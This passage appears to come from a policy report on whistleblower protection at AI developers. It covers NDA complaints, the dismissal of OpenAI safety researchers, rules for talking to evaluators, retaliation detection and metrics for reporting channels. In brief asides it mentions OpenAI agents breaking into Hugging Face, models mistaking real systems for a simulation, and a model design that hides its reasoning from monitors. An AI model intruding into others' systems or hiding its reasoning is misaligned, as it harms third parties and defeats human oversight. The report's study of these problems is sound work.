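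Whistleblower Network News reported that the letter alleged at least four violations. These included non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC and a requirement that staff get prior consent before disclosing certain information. VCPost's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to investigate restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports that the whistleblowers also alleged that the agreements made employees give up their right to federal whistleblower awards. Such a waiver would matter even to someone who never planned to claim an award, because the prospect of payment is one of the few things that offsets the risk of losing a career.

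OpenAI said at the time that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Senators demanded answers from the company. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, called the senators' requests "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI*. The SEC does not appear to have announced any outcome. Senator Chuck Grassley's office still described the restrictive agreements as "alleged" when it promoted his whistleblower bill the following year.

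### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. *OpenAI #8*, an AI newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, gives Aschenbrenner's account of what happened. He wrote a memo criticising the company's security and got no response. After a major security incident he shared the memo with the board, and the company reprimanded him for it. It then looked for a reason to dismiss him and settled on a leak. He says the company told him explicitly that it would not have dismissed him without the memo.

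The alleged leak was a brainstorming document that Aschenbrenner shared with three outside researchers. He called it benign, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, and said it contained nothing confidential. In July 2024 an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

By his account, he had also refused to sign the letter in which most of the staff demanded the board's resignation after it dismissed Altman, which is another possible motive. A court would have to decide what part the memo, the refusal and the document each played, and no court has heard the case. The memo may not have been a protected report, because California's general whistleblower law covers suspected violations of law, and weak security is not necessarily illegal. If his account is accurate, OpenAI punished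 him for reporting a security problem to its own directors, which is what internal channels are for.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which Hindustan Times reprinted from The Wall Street Journal. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on the value of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In the summer of 2026 Balesni argued inside OpenAI that companies should agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. He discussed this with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was the contact for METR and Redwood Research in the Hugging Face investigation.

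On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Security staff asked three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the employees had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood. About a week later the company called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies that he gave confidential information to reporters.

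The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI told them. The table combines the Journal's reporting with KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | Spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he shared |
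| Tomek Korbak | Dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Nobody told him what he had said or when, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Jasmine Wang | Repeatedly opened an executive's e-mail | Had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

All three say that they never shared confidential information outside the company, and they call the stated reasons pretexts.

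OpenAI maintains that "a thorough investigation" found the three had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, but it has given few details. It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the mailbox itself, which leaves unclear what it did object to. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

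OpenAI had grounds to worry about leaks. The Free Press Journal noted that, weeks earlier, police had arrested a man accused of bugging the company's meeting rooms. OpenAI's policy also lists using non-approved communication channels as an example of misconduct, so the researchers could have broken a written rule by using Signal. Mowshowitz acknowledged that a company may have legal reasons not to publish accusations against former staff, although he thought most outside observers believed the researchers.

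Outsiders cannot tell what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, who received it, or whether the people who decided on the dismissals knew about the concerns the three had raised. They also cannot tell how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal for work, which would be especially useful to know. The rule would look like an excuse if dozens of colleagues did the same and kept their jobs, but genuine if the company dismissed others who had never criticised it. Balesni himself raised a third possibility. In a post quoted by The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he wrote that he partly wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

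Their internal warnings may have been protected reports, depending on what they contained. If the three could show that a protected report contributed to the decision, OpenAI would face the heavy burden of proof in SB 53. The case for protecting conversations with an outside safety group is much weaker, because no California statute covered earlier lists such groups as recipients of protected reports.

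On 29 October Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason for dismissal, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

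Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they probably made other staff more cautious. Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has surveyed those colleagues. But employees who see three safety researchers lose their jobs, and cannot find out which rule they broke, have no way to be sure they are following it.

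### When a warning is also a leak

As with Aschenbrenner's document and the Signal chats, a single message to an outside researcher can both warn about safety and breach confidentiality, so it is hard to tell from the message alone why a company punished it.

OpenAI distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements forbid for current and former staff unless the law protects the disclosure. A tester can report that a team skipped a test without explaining how the model works, but the distinction is hard to maintain when the danger comes from the model's design. For example, whether people can read a model's reasoning depends partly on its architecture, which is among a developer's most valuable secrets. Disputes between evaluators and laboratories often arise because information a company regards as crucial intellectual property is also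 relevant to a model's risks, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

Timing is also poor evidence of retaliation in leak investigations. Staff who work closely with evaluators have the most opportunities both to raise awkward concerns and to mishandle information, so a company that investigates a leak honestly will question many of its internal critics.

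### Rules for talking to evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has begun to give six researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, access like that of employees. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). Anthropic can require METR to remove information in these categories from its reports, but METR may state publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

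An Anthropic researcher can work out in advance what is allowed, which the three at OpenAI say they could not do. But the exception for architecture covers the subject that Balesni and Korbak were most worried about. An Anthropic researcher with the same worry would know that she must not describe the design to METR, but she would still have a danger to report. The company could let her ask a named person for permission, and require that person to tell METR whenever they refuse. METR would then know that a concern exists, even without the details.

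OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. The agreements let the evaluators talk with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators do not get access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. All three dismissed researchers regard the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

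Apollo may not publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The condition keeps an employee's mistaken remark from becoming a published finding. But Apollo may have to show OpenAI what an employee said, and if only a few people could have said it, OpenAI can guess who did. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, but these would help only if the company does not learn who said what.

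In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. A usable rule could fit on one page. It would list the organisations and the people at each, the approved ways to communicate, and the kinds of information staff must not share. It would also name someone who answers questions within a working day, and state that nobody will be disciplined for following that person's answer.

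A company has good reason to want a record of what its staff tell outsiders, such as evaluators, and disappearing messages destroy that record. But staff have good reason not to criticise an executive on an approved system that the executive's security team can read. The evaluator could keep the record instead, and agree to give it only to an independent investigator.

### Before dismissing someone who has reported

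Korbak says that OpenAI gave him its reasons only verbally. A company should give anyone it dismisses a written statement of the rule they broke, what they did and when. Employers often avoid this because an employee can use the document in court. That is also why it is useful, since an employer that has committed to one reason cannot easily give another later. Privacy is a weak objection, because only the person it concerns would receive the statement, and they can decide whether to publish it.

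When that person has raised a concern, someone independent should also review the decision before it takes effect. The reviewer could be an outside director, or a lawyer who will not defend the company if the case goes to court. The main questions are factual:

- Did anyone involved in the decision know about the report?
- Did the company begin its investigation of the employee before or after the report?
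- Is the rule in writing, and could the employee have known that it applied?
- What has the company done to other people who broke it?

The same reviewer should approve any leak investigation of a person whose report is still open, and should limit it to the suspected leak. Otherwise a search of someone's phone can turn into a search for any offence, which is what Aschenbrenner says OpenAI did to him.

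A company that is worried about its secrets can suspend the employee's access on the first day and keep paying them until the review ends. For an engineer who earns $557,000 a year in salary and shares, two weeks of this would cost about $21,000. That is small compared with the harm of dismissing the wrong person or discouraging the rest of the team from speaking up.

The review misses people who report anonymously, because the company does not know they need it. Once the company tells an employee it plans to dismiss her, she could share her case number and password from the integrity line. Only the reporter should have these, so they would prove that she wrote the report, and she could decide whether being identified was worth it.

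### How common is retaliation?

No survey appears to have measured the rate of retaliation at AI companies. Studies of other workplaces give very different rates, largely because they surveyed different groups.

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee alleged that they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These were serious frauds that became public, so the figure is weak evidence of how often employees face retaliation when a company quietly acts on their report.

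The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed federal staff in 2010 and received about 42,000 replies. Among those who had reported wrongdoing and thought others had identified them as the source, about a third perceived threats or reprisals. The sample is broad, but federal employees have far stronger job protection than staff at a technology company.

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, regularly surveys employees across industries. Among US employees who had reported misconduct, the share who said they had experienced retaliation rose from 44% in its 2017 survey to 79% in 2020. Employers' behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much in three years, so some of the rise probably comes from changes in how the survey asked the question or who answered.

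The surveys also record what people perceived, without comparing them with colleagues who reported nothing. If a third of reporters say their managers treated them unfairly afterwards, but a quarter of all staff would say the same in any year, reporting would account for only about eight percentage points of the reporters' rate. The surveys can also miss retaliation, since a person may never learn that a manager argued against her promotion.

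### Finding retaliation after a report

Under its policy, OpenAI may check in with a reporter 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask whether they need support or have suffered retaliation. AIWI welcomed this step. But the check applies only to "certain types of concerns", such as retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace. The policy does not list AI Safety Concerns among its examples, and because OpenAI does not treat reviews of them as formal investigations, there may be no closing date to count from. Extending the check to these concerns would take almost no extra work.

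A check after 45 days also comes too early for the slower forms of retaliation. If a case closes in April, the company would call by the middle of June, but a low performance rating might not arrive until December. Further checks after six and twelve months, and after each round of pay and share awards, would catch more of it. The caller should not work for the reporter's manager or for anyone the report accused.

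Asking people about retaliation reveals only what they have noticed and are willing to mention. A company can also match each reporter with several colleagues who made no report but had the same kind of job, the same level and similar ratings before the report, then compare their later ratings, pay, share awards, promotions and departures. Matching on earlier ratings matters because people who are already unhappy with their manager may be more likely both to report and to leave.

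Retaliation is hard to detect from departure rates because few people report. Suppose 12 employees raise concerns in a year, and 15% of similar staff normally leave within the following year. The company would expect about two of the 12 to leave. If it investigated whenever five or more left, it would raise a false alarm only about 2% of the time. But if retaliation had doubled the true departure rate to 30%, the company would still miss the problem about 72% of the time, because fewer than five would leave.

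With 60 reporters, a threshold of 15 departures would give a false alarm about 3% of the time and detect the same doubling more than 80% of the time. One company might need five years to collect that many cases, but an outside body could do it sooner by combining figures from several developers. Until then, a company should treat a normal-looking result as weak reassurance and also read the individual files.

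Anonymous reports need a different comparison because the company doesn't know whose treatment to track. It can track everyone who might have written the report, such as all four people who saw a disputed test result, and compare them with similar staff on other teams. This would also detect a manager who punished the wrong person. An outside firm should hold the list of names, since a manager could use it to retaliate, and should send the board only the totals unless the group has fared worse than its peers. In that case, an independent investigator can examine how each decision was made, and the company can correct a rating or restore lost shares without waiting for the employee to sue.

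## Measuring whether the channel works

Comparing reporters with similar colleagues can reveal retaliation, but it covers only people who spoke up. A company also needs to know how many others saw a danger and kept quiet, and whether the reports it received changed anything. Most of the relevant research is about corporate fraud.

### How much fraud do employees uncover?

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly asks its members about cases they have worked on. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases in which people used their jobs to steal from or cheat their own organisation. Tips revealed 43% of these frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%.

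Supporters of whistleblower laws quote similar figures. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, AIWI's guide to drafting legislation, Ganz and Koch (2026) wrote that whistleblower protections uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. They cite a 2018 law review article, which attributes the 40% to tips from employees. The numbers match ACFE's *2016 Report to the Nations*, in which tips revealed 39.1% of frauds and internal audit 16.5%.

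But ACFE also counted tips from customers and vendors. Employees sent 51.5% of the tips, so their tips revealed about 20% of the frauds. Another 14% of tips were anonymous, and if employees sent all of those too, the figure would be about 26%. The survey also counted tips whether or not a law protected the sender, so it can't show what effect legal protection has.

By the same calculation for 2026, employees' tips uncovered 24% to 30% of detected frauds, compared with 15% for internal audit. Employees seem to uncover more fraud than auditors, but by a smaller margin than the usual claim implies. These shares exclude frauds that nobody found, so if organisations discover only half of all frauds, employees' tips reveal roughly one in eight.

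Dyck, Morse and Zingales found a smaller share in their study of 216 alleged frauds. Employees brought about 17% of the frauds to light, industry regulators and journalists about 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The study's cases were scandals at large companies, whereas the median fraud in the 2026 survey cost $104,000. Colleagues are probably more likely to notice someone inflating invoices than a chief executive misstating profits. Employees at AI companies could likewise miss the most dangerous decisions, which may involve only a few senior people.

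Tips are also slow. In the 2026 survey, the typical fraud uncovered by a tip had been running for 12 months, compared with six months for frauds caught by surveillance or monitoring. An AI incident can unfold much faster, as when OpenAI's agents took only days to break into Hugging Face.

### Do reporting channels reduce harm?

In ACFE's 2026 survey, the median fraud cost $100,000 and lasted 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting channel, compared with $150,000 and 17 months at organisations without one. In the 2016 survey, tips revealed 47.3% of frauds at organisations with hotlines and 28.2% at those without.

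Organisations with hotlines differ from those without in other ways, including size. In 2016, about a quarter of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline, compared with about three-quarters of larger ones, and the larger ones found a larger share of their frauds through tips. These figures suggest that size could account for about 6 of the 19 points between organisations with and without hotlines. Other differences are harder to adjust for. All 18 anti-fraud controls in the 2026 survey were associated with lower losses and faster detection, and a code of conduct was among the four with the largest reductions. A code of conduct is unlikely to do that much by itself, so the comparison probably reflects, in part, how well each organisation is run.

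In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports made through the vendor NAVEX's reporting systems at more than 1,000 listed American companies. The records run from 2004 to 2017, according to Security Magazine. Stubben and Welch wanted to know whether a large number of reports means that a company has more problems or that managers hear about problems in time to fix them. They found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

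*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports results from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the channel was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years (about two fewer for a company with 30) and 20.4% less paid in settlements.

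The study controls for some differences between companies, but not all. For example, managers who welcome bad news may both attract more reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. The earlier version found that companies used their channels less when their managers were better shielded from shareholders or their earnings showed more signs of manipulation. Every company in the data already had a channel, so the study compares busy channels with quiet ones and can't show the effect of introducing one.

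### Protection, anonymity and rewards

Few studies test whether particular features of a whistleblower system produce more useful reports. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found only a few published empirical studies of whistleblowing in general. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and collected information about each person's motives. Fear of retaliation discouraged more than 40% of the whistleblowers. Money helped motivate 27%, although rewards were rarely available, and only 13% reported anonymously.

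Beri and Baker recommend that a government office for AI whistleblowers offer protection, anonymity and rewards. They acknowledge that their sample is small and includes only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. This is a particular problem for the finding about fear, because the sample includes people who spoke up despite being afraid but not those who stayed silent out of fear, whom legal protection might have helped most.

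The evidence on rewards is somewhat stronger. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, against 14% in other industries. Health care companies do much of their business with the government, and the False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. But health care also differs in other ways, such as the unusually good records that medical billing leaves.

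Beri and Baker suggest paying whistleblowers part of the resulting penalty, perhaps the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays. SB 53's largest penalty is $1 million, so the reward would be at most $300,000. That is little more than half the median yearly pay cited earlier for Anthropic's engineers, who could also lose shares worth far more. Such rewards would matter only if the penalties were much larger.

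Rewards for reporting to a regulator might also draw reports away from companies. Stubben and Welch found that accounting concerns made up a smaller share of internal reports after the Dodd-Frank Act introduced SEC whistleblower rewards in 2010. Employees may have taken those concerns to the SEC instead, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of report increased. The earlier version of the study found no sign that companies with more internal reports also had more reports to regulators.

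The evidence on anonymity shows mainly that people use it and that their reports are often sound. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) found that online reports were more likely than telephone reports to be anonymous, but that investigators still confirmed a large share of them. Nobody knows how many of the anonymous reporters would have reported under their own names.

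A channel might do harm if the company rarely acts on what it learns. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) reports a laboratory experiment on channels in organisations that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which it describes as the usual practice. It warns that such a channel can create a false impression of compliance. The stakes in a laboratory are much lower than in a career, but some OpenAI employees faced a similar problem when they e-mailed executives and saw nothing change.

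A company could run its own trial by explaining the anonymous line to a random half of its teams three months before the others. An employer with 4,000 staff might receive only about 16 reports of all kinds in that time, too few to compare the two groups. The company could instead ask both groups whether they know how to report a danger and whether they would.

### How far the fraud research applies to AI

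Fraud usually leaves records, such as invoices and bank statements, that an investigator can check. Some AI safety reports, such as one about a skipped test, can be checked in a similar way, so the fraud research is a reasonable guide to them.

Other AI safety reports are forecasts, and two competent evaluators can disagree about whether the same results show that a model would help someone build a weapon. If the company acts on a warning, the harm may never happen, and nobody can show that the reporter was right. If it ignores a warning that has a 2% chance of coming true, it will avoid the harm 98% of the time. Researchers would therefore learn very little about a channel from how often its warnings came true.

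The outcomes are also too rare to study in the same way. Stubben and Welch needed more than 1,000 companies and many lawsuits and fines. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and a disaster at any of them would be rare, so a similar study would probably take decades to find an effect.

### What is known inside AI companies

There is little public evidence from inside AI companies. Many of the insiders who spoke to AIWI didn't know or trust their company's system, but people who talk to a whistleblower support group are probably more worried than their colleagues. The Future of Life Institute's scores are based mainly on documents that companies have published. Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of staff at any AI company, as the US nuclear regulator has done for its own staff.

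No frontier developer appears to publish how many reports it receives either, although more than half of the Dutch companies in the study mentioned earlier do. California's large developers could easily produce these figures, since they already have to share each report with their directors. SB 53 also requires the state's Attorney General to report anonymised totals of the reports it reviews from covered employees every year, starting in 2027. Those totals will be hard to interpret, since a company could generate no reports because its own channel works well or because its staff are too afraid to report.

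Publishing case counts could expose reporters. If a company announces that it received one AI safety report last year and confirmed it, the reporter's colleagues may be able to work out who sent it. Companies could avoid this by publishing three-year totals, or several developers could give their figures to an outside body that publishes only the sum.

### Seven indicators and how they mislead

A board can track the seven indicators in the table. Most of the benchmarks come from NAVEX, whose data cover 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations in 2025. The lower figure for anonymity is the share of American reports made anonymously in the previous year's NAVEX edition, as Littler noted. The higher one comes from Safecall (2026), which sells reporting lines. The board figure is the share of fraud cases in ACFE's 2026 survey in which someone alerted the board after the fraud came to light.

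| Indicator | Benchmark from other industries |
|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees a year | 1.65 at the median organisation |
| Share of reports that are anonymous | 52% to 56% |
| Share of reports substantiated | 44% |
| Days to a decision | 28 (median) |
| Share of cases reaching the board | 25%, for fraud |
| Retaliation claims | 16% substantiated |
| Test reports handled correctly | None published |

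The number of reports depends partly on what a company counts. NAVEX found that organisations that track reports from every route, including concerns staff raise outside the hotline and website, record more than those that track only some routes. A company that starts logging concerns raised with managers will therefore record more reports even if nobody behaves differently.

Morrison (2026) notes in *Benchmarking* that the benchmark also leaves out organisations that received fewer than ten reports. An organisation with 300 employees needs 3.3 reports per 100 employees to be included, so a small developer shouldn't conclude from the benchmark that it receives unusually few. The benchmark figure is lower for organisations based in Europe. NAVEX (2025) put it at 0.67 in 2024, less than half the North American figure.

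Executives can also deliberately reduce the number of reports. NAVEX Global's (2018) summary of the Stubben and Welch study reported that many leadership teams had set a goal of zero reports. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling staff that the channel exists.

The share of reports that are anonymous can fall because employees trust the channel less. Suppose a company receives 60 reports, 30 of them anonymous. Someone then leaks a reporter's name, and the next year 20 people who would have used the anonymous line keep quiet. The anonymous share falls from 50% to 25%, which looks like growing trust. The board should look at the number of anonymous reports as well as their share, and at how often reporters reply to investigators' questions.

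A high substantiation rate is a poor target for AI safety reports. In the earlier example of a costly delay, holding the release was worthwhile if the danger had more than a 1% chance of being real. A channel in which only one urgent warning in 20 proves correct could therefore be very valuable. A manager can match the 44% benchmark by discouraging unsure people from reporting. The rate also depends on definitions. OpenAI doesn't treat its reviews of AI Safety Concerns as investigations, so a correct warning might never count as substantiated.

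The median time to close a case doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and those may be the most important. If a company closes 64 workplace complaints in ten days each and two safety reports in 200 days each, its median is still ten days. Cases that remain open don't affect the median. NAVEX reported that the median rose from 21 days to 28 in a year. A company could lower its own median by dismissing reports sooner. For safety reports, the board should see the longest time to closure and the share that the company decided before the release or other event they concerned.

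Measuring how many days pass before a director reads the original report, and whether the board can still change the decision by then, is more useful than measuring the share of reports that reach the board. California's rules should bring every report made through a large developer's anonymous process to directors, so that share could be 100%. But a director might see a report only as one line in a quarterly summary, after the model has shipped.

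Few retaliation claims may mean that managers behave well or that people are too frightened to complain again. NAVEX warns against treating a low number as reassuring. The low substantiation rate is also ambiguous, because some people probably mistake an ordinary setback for retaliation, but companies may also be reluctant to find against their own managers. The comparisons of pay, ratings and departures described earlier don't depend on anyone making a claim.

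### A year without a safety report

Suppose an AI company with 4,000 employees receives reports at the median rate of 1.65 per 100 employees, or 66 a year. Most will have nothing to do with AI. In the data that Stubben and Welch analysed, 54.9% of reports concerned human resources issues such as harassment and discrimination. If 2% of the 66 reports concern the safety of its models, the company should expect 1.32 such reports a year.

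If people report independently of one another, the number of reports in a year follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur. With 1.32 reports expected per year, the chance of receiving none is *e*⁻¹·³², or about 27%. A company with a healthy channel would therefore receive no AI safety reports in more than one year in four, on average.

The 2% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows the chance of a silent year for a company with 4,000 staff. Its highest reporting rate, 3.1 per 100 employees, is the benchmark's total reports divided by its total employees. The rate is this high because some organisations receive far more reports than the median one.

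| Reports per 100 employees | 1% concern AI safety | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (median, Europe) | 76% | 59% | 26% |
| 1.65 (median, all regions) | 52% | 27% | 4% |
| 3.1 (all reports ÷ all employees) | 29% | 9% | Under 1% |

Two comparisons help to judge the guess. In 2002, Congress required listed companies to have reporting channels because of accounting scandals, yet accounting concerns made up only 0.7% of the reports that Stubben and Welch studied. At that share, a company with 66 reports a year would receive about one accounting report every two years. The US nuclear regulator, which had roughly 4,000 staff, received 28 formal technical objections in about ten years, or nearly three a year, which would be about 4% of the company's 66 reports. An AI company probably falls somewhere between the two, depending on how many of its staff work on safety.

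Silence is still some evidence that a channel is broken. Suppose a director sees a 20% chance that the channel is broken, meaning that three out of four people who would otherwise report a danger stay quiet. A broken channel would produce a silent year 72% of the time. After one such year, the director should raise the estimate from 20% to about 40%, and after two in a row to about 64%. One silent year is a reason to check the channel, but it doesn't prove that the company is safe or that employees are afraid to report.

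Several companies would learn much more by pooling their counts. Five developers of this size should together expect between six and seven AI safety reports a year, and if their channels were healthy, they would almost never have a year with none. A start-up with 200 staff would more likely than not go ten years without such a report, even with a healthy channel.

### Surveys and test reports

Because the counts are so small, a company has to measure the channel in ways that don't depend on a real danger arising. It can survey staff on whether they know how to report a danger outside their management line, whether they would, and what they think would happen next. Using the nuclear regulator's questions would give the company results to compare its own with.

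The most useful survey question is whether, in the past year, the respondent saw something they thought senior leaders needed to know but didn't, and what they did about it. Suppose an outside firm sends this question to the 400 staff who work on or near safety, and 240 reply. Twelve say they saw something like this, three of them told someone outside their team, and the channel's log for the year is empty. The board now knows that staff had concerns and didn't use the channel to report them. Some of the nine who kept quiet may have been mistaken about the danger, but an investigator could have checked if they had reported it.

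Survey results may be biased because people who distrust the company may not trust its survey either, so the 160 who didn't reply may be more frightened than those who did. The survey firm should keep individual answers from the company and should not publish results for small teams, since a manager could easily work out which of four people had kept a concern to themselves. If the response rate among safety staff is much lower than elsewhere in the company, the board should ask why.

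A test report checks what happens after someone reports. A director could ask an outside lawyer to file an anonymous report that a retired model had gone out with a test missing, after someone has altered a copy of that model's records to match. The director can then record:

- when a person, as opposed to an automatic reply, first responded;
- whether anyone copied the records before questioning the team;
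- whether the handler showed the report to the people it concerned;
- how long it took to reach someone who could have stopped a release;
- whether the closing message dealt with the actual claim.

Some test reports should accuse an executive who normally receives reports, to check whether the system sends those reports to someone else. All executives should agree in advance that they may be accused in a test, and the director should correct the file afterwards so that no false accusation stays on anyone's record.

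The main danger is that a handler who knows about the tests will mistake a real report for a test. Anthropic's models made a similar mistake this year when they treated real computer systems as part of a simulation. The company should forbid anyone to close a report or slow work on it because they suspect it is a test. Only the director who ordered a test should be able to end it.

A few successful tests are weak evidence that a channel works. A channel that mishandles one report in four would still pass four tests in a row 32% of the time, and ten in a row about 6% of the time. Because the testers are already willing to report, the tests also can't show whether an evaluator who finds something alarming a week before a launch would report it, so the company needs the survey as well.
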